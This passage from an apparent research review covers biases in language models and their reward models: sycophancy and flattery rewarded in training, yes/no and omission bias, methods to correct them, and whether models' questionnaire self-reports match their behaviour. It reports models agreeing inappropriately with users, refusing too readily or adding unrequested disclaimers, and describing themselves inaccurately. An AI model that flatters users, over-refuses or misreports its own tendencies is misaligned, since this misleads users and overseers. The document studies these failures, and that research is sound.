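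Language models that act as raters can add their own biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three such models preferred the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a machine rater's instructions could affect the trained model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on rewards from a language model whose grading criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasised criteria had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

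### An experiment on "no" and inaction

No published study appears to have shown that raters or reward models favour "no" or inaction in dilemmas, although the methods to test this already exist. Work on preference data has concentrated on agreement and style, and none of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidates concerns inaction or the word "no".

The tester could start with Lee and colleagues' paired stories, which reverse the default, and add to each story a question about the opposite course. This gives the same four versions as the roommate test. For each version, the tester writes one answer in favour of each course and matches the two answers in length, tone and quality of reasoning. Human raters choose between the two answers, and reward models score both. Different raters see different versions. The rewards in this table are invented.

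| Situation | Question | Answer that means helping | Reward for helping minus reward for not helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call (helping is an action) | Do you leave? | Yes | −0.3 |
| On the call (helping is an action) | Do you stay? | No | +0.1 |
| With your roommate (helping is an omission) | Do you stay? | Yes | +0.1 |
| With your roommate (helping is an omission) | Do you leave? | No | +0.5 |

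The average advantage of helping is +0.3 when "no" means helping and −0.1 when "yes" means helping. Half the difference, 0.2, is the reward for the word "no" itself. This is the same gap that moved the model from 50% to 88% in the earlier example. Comparing the two situations in the same way gives a separate reward of 0.2 for inaction. The average of all four rows, +0.1, is a general preference for helping.

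In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. A tester could use the same method for a quick preliminary test, comparing the scores for a bare "yes" and a bare "no". The reward models overvalued common words and were sensitive to how the prompt was framed, so the tester should use all four versions here too. The tester still needs to score full answers, because a one-word reply is unlike most of what a reward model scores in training.

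The human part of the test needs many raters. The tester needs about 780 independent comparisons, spread over many dilemmas, for an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference, and about 4,900 for the same chance of detecting a 52% preference.

Matched answers show what raters like when everything else is equal, but a reward model learns from unmatched answers. The tester should therefore also search existing preference data for requests for advice. A regression like Sharma and colleagues' could include whether an answer begins with "no" and whether it recommends leaving things as they are. If answers that begin with "no" win more often in the real data but not in the matched pairs, the raters were probably responding to another feature that these answers tend to share.

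Even a clear reward gap would not prove that the gap causes the chat model's lean. To show that, the tester has to train two sets of models from the same instruction-tuned model, with several random seeds in each. One set uses the original comparisons, and the other uses comparisons adjusted so that "yes" and "no" win equally often on mirrored questions. If only the first set develops the lean, the preference data caused it. If both do, the more likely sources are the starting model and the model underlying the reward model. A second reward model with a different base would help to separate these two.

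### Correcting the reward

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs. The researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature to teach the reward models that adding the feature doesn't make an answer better. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

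| Feature | Choosing the version with the feature | Disagreeing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

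Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement was clear for only two of the five features. The correction may have gone too far for agreement with the user, because the reward models already chose the agreeable version less often than people did. General accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The researchers tested only the corrected reward models, so the results don't show how a chat model trained with them would behave.

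The same method could backfire for yes–no bias. If "no" appeared only in losing answers, the reward model would learn to favour "yes". The new pairs would have to include both a question and its opposite, with the same course of action winning both times, so that neither word predicts the winner.

Fein and colleagues changed the reward models without retraining them. They compared a reward model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for answers with and without a feature. The average difference gives a direction, which they removed from the activations before the model calculated the reward. In the oldest reward model, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correcting for length or position, and stayed at 70.1% after correcting for uncertainty. The method failed for sycophancy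 because reducing agreement with users who were wrong caused other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

Shapira and colleagues derive a different correction, the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from increasing agreement. In the yes/no example, it would subtract 0.2 from the reward for "no" and leave the model saying "no" 50% of the time. But if instruction tuning had already made the model say "no" 70% of the time, this penalty would only keep it at 70%.

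### Giving less weight to suspicious comparisons

Another approach leaves the answers alone and reduces the influence of comparisons in which the rater seems to have made a biased choice. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias. The comparison then received a weight of

w = σ(k(θ − D))

The weight falls to one half at the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. The weight multiplies the reward difference in the rater formula, so a comparison with a weight near zero has little effect on the reward model.

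The main test used about 29,000 decision problems covering 29 biases, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A Mistral 7B model trained with the variable weights answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With ordinary fixed weights, it answered correctly only about 1.7% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. The formula predicts this amplification of the raters' bias. When the simulated raters were evenly split, the model trained with fixed weights scored 47.9%, close to its score before training.

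The method lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by only 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to 0 for the change. But its success depends on how well the judging model recognises each bias. The trained model gained more than 80 points over the fixed-weight version where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but at most one point where it was below 55%. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong.

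Real raters with a slight bias are a much subtler problem than simulated raters who are wrong 75% of the time. The judge, like the raters, gets only one comparison at a time. To detect a bias toward "no", it would also need the choice made when the question was reversed, which ordinary preference data rarely includes.

### Steering a finished model

Someone with access to a chat model's internal activations can also try to correct a bias while the model is answering. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogBias* with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They wrote pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut, such as paying more attention to the first option, and the other discouraging it. They subtracted the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for the other to get a direction associated with the bias. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction from the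 model's activations as it answered new questions.

Bias scores fell by 26% to 32%. Llama's average score across 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 1.1 points when the correction targeted a tendency to pick the first option, but by 19.0 points when it targeted biases in judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number.

In a control experiment, steering in random directions also reduced the bias scores, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual processing and have little to do with the bias. Huang and colleagues searched 31 steering strengths at three layers of each model, using 100 questions for each family of biases. Picking the best of 93 settings tends to exaggerate the benefit unless the researcher checks it on new questions.

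*CogBias* didn't test omission bias or a tendency to answer "no". Anyone who tries steering against them should also steer along random directions at the same strength, and should measure the model's stance as well as its bias, because a model disrupted into answering at random would also have a bias of zero.

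## Comparing models with people

A model that scores higher than people on a psychological test doesn't necessarily have more of the trait the test measures. The comparison is fairly direct with a flip pair, because the score is the difference between two sets of choices. A questionnaire score is harder to interpret. Psychologists treat certain answers as a sign of conscientiousness because research on people links those answers to conscientious behaviour, and that link may not exist in a language model.

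### What a questionnaire score means

Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes validity from reliability, since a test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing.

Suppose a questionnaire includes the statements "I finish work on time" and "I leave jobs half done". Its score can be treated as a measure of conscientiousness in people if their answers are consistent, so that those who agree with the first statement tend to disagree with the second, and if the score predicts behaviour, such as who hands in work late. A tester who gives the questionnaire to models has to show that both conditions hold for models too.

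Models often fail the first check. *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between average agreement with statements that point towards a trait and average agreement with statements that point away from it. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in language models, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's. Using equal numbers of both kinds of statement cancels the effect of a habit of agreeing on the total score, but these figures suggest that little else is left to measure in models.

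Models match people more closely on some questionnaires. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-in survey respondents, compared how items group together in models' and people's answers, on a measure where 1 means the same grouping. On a questionnaire about work performance, the models averaged 0.83, far above the 0.37 expected by chance. On one about engagement at work, they averaged 0.86, but chance would give 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models were not clearly above that. The audit also checked whether subscales measured different things. In the models, an average of 67% of the pairs of subscales overlapped too much to count as separate, compared with 4 of 12 pairs in people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found a similar overlap on a larger scale. Across 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of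 the variance between models.

Comparing a model's average score with people's requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. The item "I finish work on time" may not meet this condition, because a chatbot has no deadlines. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, treats invariance as necessary for such comparisons, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls differences in average scores uninterpretable without it.

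That standard may be too strict. *GYROval* points out that a widely used index of human values doesn't meet it across countries. The rating format may also be at fault. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which the values in models' free text largely formed the pattern that theory predicts. A failed questionnaire therefore doesn't prove that a model has no stable tendencies.

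### Do self-descriptions predict behaviour?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and task behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction more often than the rest. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no clear effect on how often they gave way to a user.

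The study also compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning made answers to the Big Five questionnaire 40% less variable and more flattering, with higher scores for openness and agreeableness and lower scores for neuroticism. The answers were still a poor guide to how the models behaved.

Broad traits are weak predictors of behaviour in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific behaviour, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.40 on three of the four tasks, which is within the human range. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07.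 On the fourth task, which measured stereotyping, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it.

When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link collapsed for sycophancy but remained for honesty and stereotyping. Some of the 0.40 therefore probably came from models matching answers they had given earlier in the same conversation. Separate conversations are the more relevant test, because a customer's conversation with a chatbot doesn't normally begin with the chatbot answering a questionnaire.

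Writing a questionnaire specifically for models may not make their self-descriptions match their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers formed five highly reliable scales, but when people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, the average correlation between those ratings and the models' self-descriptions was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

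The correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them was −0.14 for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. With 25 models, the correlation for any one scale is imprecise, but the interval for the average across scales rules out a strong link overall. Asking a model whether it tends to recommend inaction therefore can't replace testing it on dilemmas.

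Contreras also found that, on a scale measuring how well a model adapts to and engages with users, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A tester who checked the questionnaire only against the judges could have wrongly concluded that it worked.

### Using models in place of human participants

Surveys are expensive and some groups are hard to reach, so a model that answered survey questions as those groups do would be very useful. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested how closely 43 models' answers resembled those of the US population. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from a yearly US Census Bureau survey and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They then shuffled the answer choices and averaged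 over the different orders.

Before the answer options were shuffled, the models markedly preferred the one labelled "A", and this preference was about as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. After shuffling, the base models divided their answers almost evenly on every question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The fine-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but only the larger models seemed to move closer to the census responses. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census responses on 19 of the 25 questions.

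An even split can look like agreement with a particular group. The study measured the distance between a model and a group by adding up, over the possible answers,

model's share × ln(model's share / group's share)

Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time, while 55% of one group and 90% of another do. The distance is 0.005 to the first group and 0.51 to the second, so the model seems to represent the first group far better even though it would give the same answers whatever either group thought. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were also the closest to an even split within their demographic categories.

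The age of the models is a reason for caution about this result, since none is newer than Llama 3. Supporters of simulated respondents could also object that a model has no sex or employer, so spreading its answers evenly is reasonable when the prompt doesn't describe a respondent. This objection is weaker because, although it is fair for the census questions, the same relationship appeared in opinion surveys.

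The strongest evidence that language models can simulate people is the success of base models in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, but those models had long records of each participant's behaviour, which a survey researcher may not have. If base models also do better than fine-tuned ones on surveys, the chat model is the wrong version to use. Researchers would still need to check either version against real members of the group they are simulating.

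### Experiments without claims about minds

Other researchers run psychological experiments to learn about the models themselves. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's behaviour is what ultimately matters to its users and is often too complex to predict from its internal workings. Outsiders can also run such experiments on commercial models whose workings are secret, and they can do so without deciding whether models have minds. Hagendorff and colleagues are sceptical of models' self-reports and favour experiments in which competing explanations predict different answers, as in the four versions of the roommate story.

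It is difficult to rule out other explanations for a model's humanlike answers, as an early example shows. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the model 12 short, mostly well-known problems. It solved six and made a typical human mistake on the other six, so all 12 answers could have come from a person. One problem showed four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When the researchers listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K instead.

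Critics can use this result to argue that a model's human-like answers may be memorised or accidental, but an experiment revealed this problem, and better experiments can avoid it. Binz and Schulz then used program-generated problems, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. On those choices, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. In a separate analysis of choices between gambles, it showed three of six known human biases, including the certainty effect.

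There is also a dispute about whether to describe the results in psychological terms. Hagendorff and colleagues defend these terms because they help explain behaviour even when nobody can match them to a mechanism, as is often the case with people. The objection is that the names can mislead. "Compassion fade", for example, means that people become less willing to help as the number of people in need grows. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) test for it by having a model compare two chatbots' answers, first under invented names such as "System Star" and then under the chatbots' real names. They treat a change in verdict as evidence of the bias. Nobody in the test needs help, so the result can't be used to predict how the model would treat disaster victims.

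It is safer to name a model's bias after a human one when the test changes the same thing for models as for people. Tests of the certainty effect do this by offering models and people the same prizes, and some tests of omission bias do it by reversing which option is the default. Even then, the shared name doesn't explain the behavior. People might prefer inaction because they fear blame, while a model might prefer it because the example answers in its training recommended caution.

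### Economic biases that models share with people

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models 16 questions from research on human decision-making. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

One preference question presents two choices. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices come to the same totals, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

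The table shows the results for the four main models, which answered each question 100 times. An answer counts as "human-like" if it is irrational by the paper's standard and matches the most common human answer.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
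| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

More advanced models tended to answer preference questions more like people and belief questions more rationally. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that the trend in preferences comes partly from greater use of human feedback. This is a conjecture, because the finished models they compared also differed in size, design and training data. All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not have continued.

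Sorting answers into "rational", "human-like" and "other" can also hide an exaggerated bias. If 70% of people give an irrational answer and a model gives it every time, the model counts as human-like even though its bias is stronger. Cheung and colleagues could report that models amplified human biases because they had percentages for both people and models.

### Which people, and the same task?

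Bini and colleagues took their human answers from earlier research, some of it from the 1970s. This is common practice. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) lists 15 earlier studies. By its account, only two had their own human baseline, and ten relied on established findings.

One study collected 507 answers from people and 1,521 from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models outperformed people on a task that required applying a logical rule, but made errors similar to people's on tasks that invite mental shortcuts. The results varied with the language, so the answers of people tested in English may be a poor standard for judging a model that will be used in Hebrew.

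The right human sample depends on the claim. Cheung and colleagues used a representative US sample in Study 1, which supports a comparison between models and Americans. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is more cautious than its doctors needs to compare the model with those doctors.

People and models also need to do the same task. Bini and colleagues' prompts asked for a choice, along with a confidence level, an explanation and a label for the type of reasoning. These extra requests could make an answer more deliberate, so people should receive them too. People who complete a questionnaire in one sitting can also remember their earlier answers, while a model that gets each question in a new conversation cannot. People might then look more consistent only because they noticed that two questions were opposites. Showing each person only one version of a story avoids this.

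### Why less bias may not mean better decisions

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi question whether a model makes better decisions than people just because a fair comparison shows it is less biased. They describe two treatments, one with a 10% death rate and one with a 90% survival rate. The outcomes are identical, but most people prefer the second. A doctor might choose the positive wording to give a patient hope, so responding to it isn't always a defect.

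They also argue that correcting a bias is never neutral. If a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians and could turn and hit one pedestrian instead, both staying on course and turning are moral choices. Whoever removes the car's bias toward inaction has to decide which outcome is better, and users around the world won't all agree on that.

This argument is strong for omission bias, because people disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, but it is much weaker for yes–no bias. In Huang's terms, a developer can bring the bias b to zero without changing the stance z, and so can make the model's advice consistent without deciding whether the call matters more than the roommate. Dentella and colleagues are still right that consistency isn't enough, since a model could recommend the wrong course every time.

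### Does biased advice change what people decide?

The harm from a biased adviser depends on whether people follow it. Dentella and colleagues write that people tend to trust automated tools too much and often believe a model even when it is wrong. Maier mentioned research in which people rated models' moral advice highly, which also makes an effect on users plausible. But people may trust advice without acting on it. Cheung and colleagues, Bini and colleagues, and Grander and colleagues compared models' answers with people's, so their studies can't show whether a model's lean towards "no" changes what its users do.

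A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two opposite wordings of a dilemma. Half of each group would also see the advice a model gave for that wording. The effect of the biased advice would be the difference in choices between the two wordings among people who saw the advice, minus the same difference among people who didn't.

Suppose one person in five does whatever the model recommends, the others ignore it, and the wording has no effect on people by itself. A model with a gap of 33.7 points, the largest in Cheung and colleagues' Study 3, would then shift decisions by about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, the tester would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, each making one decision. Some participants should also be free to question the model themselves, because anyone who asks the question with both wordings may notice the contradiction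 and stop relying on the advice.
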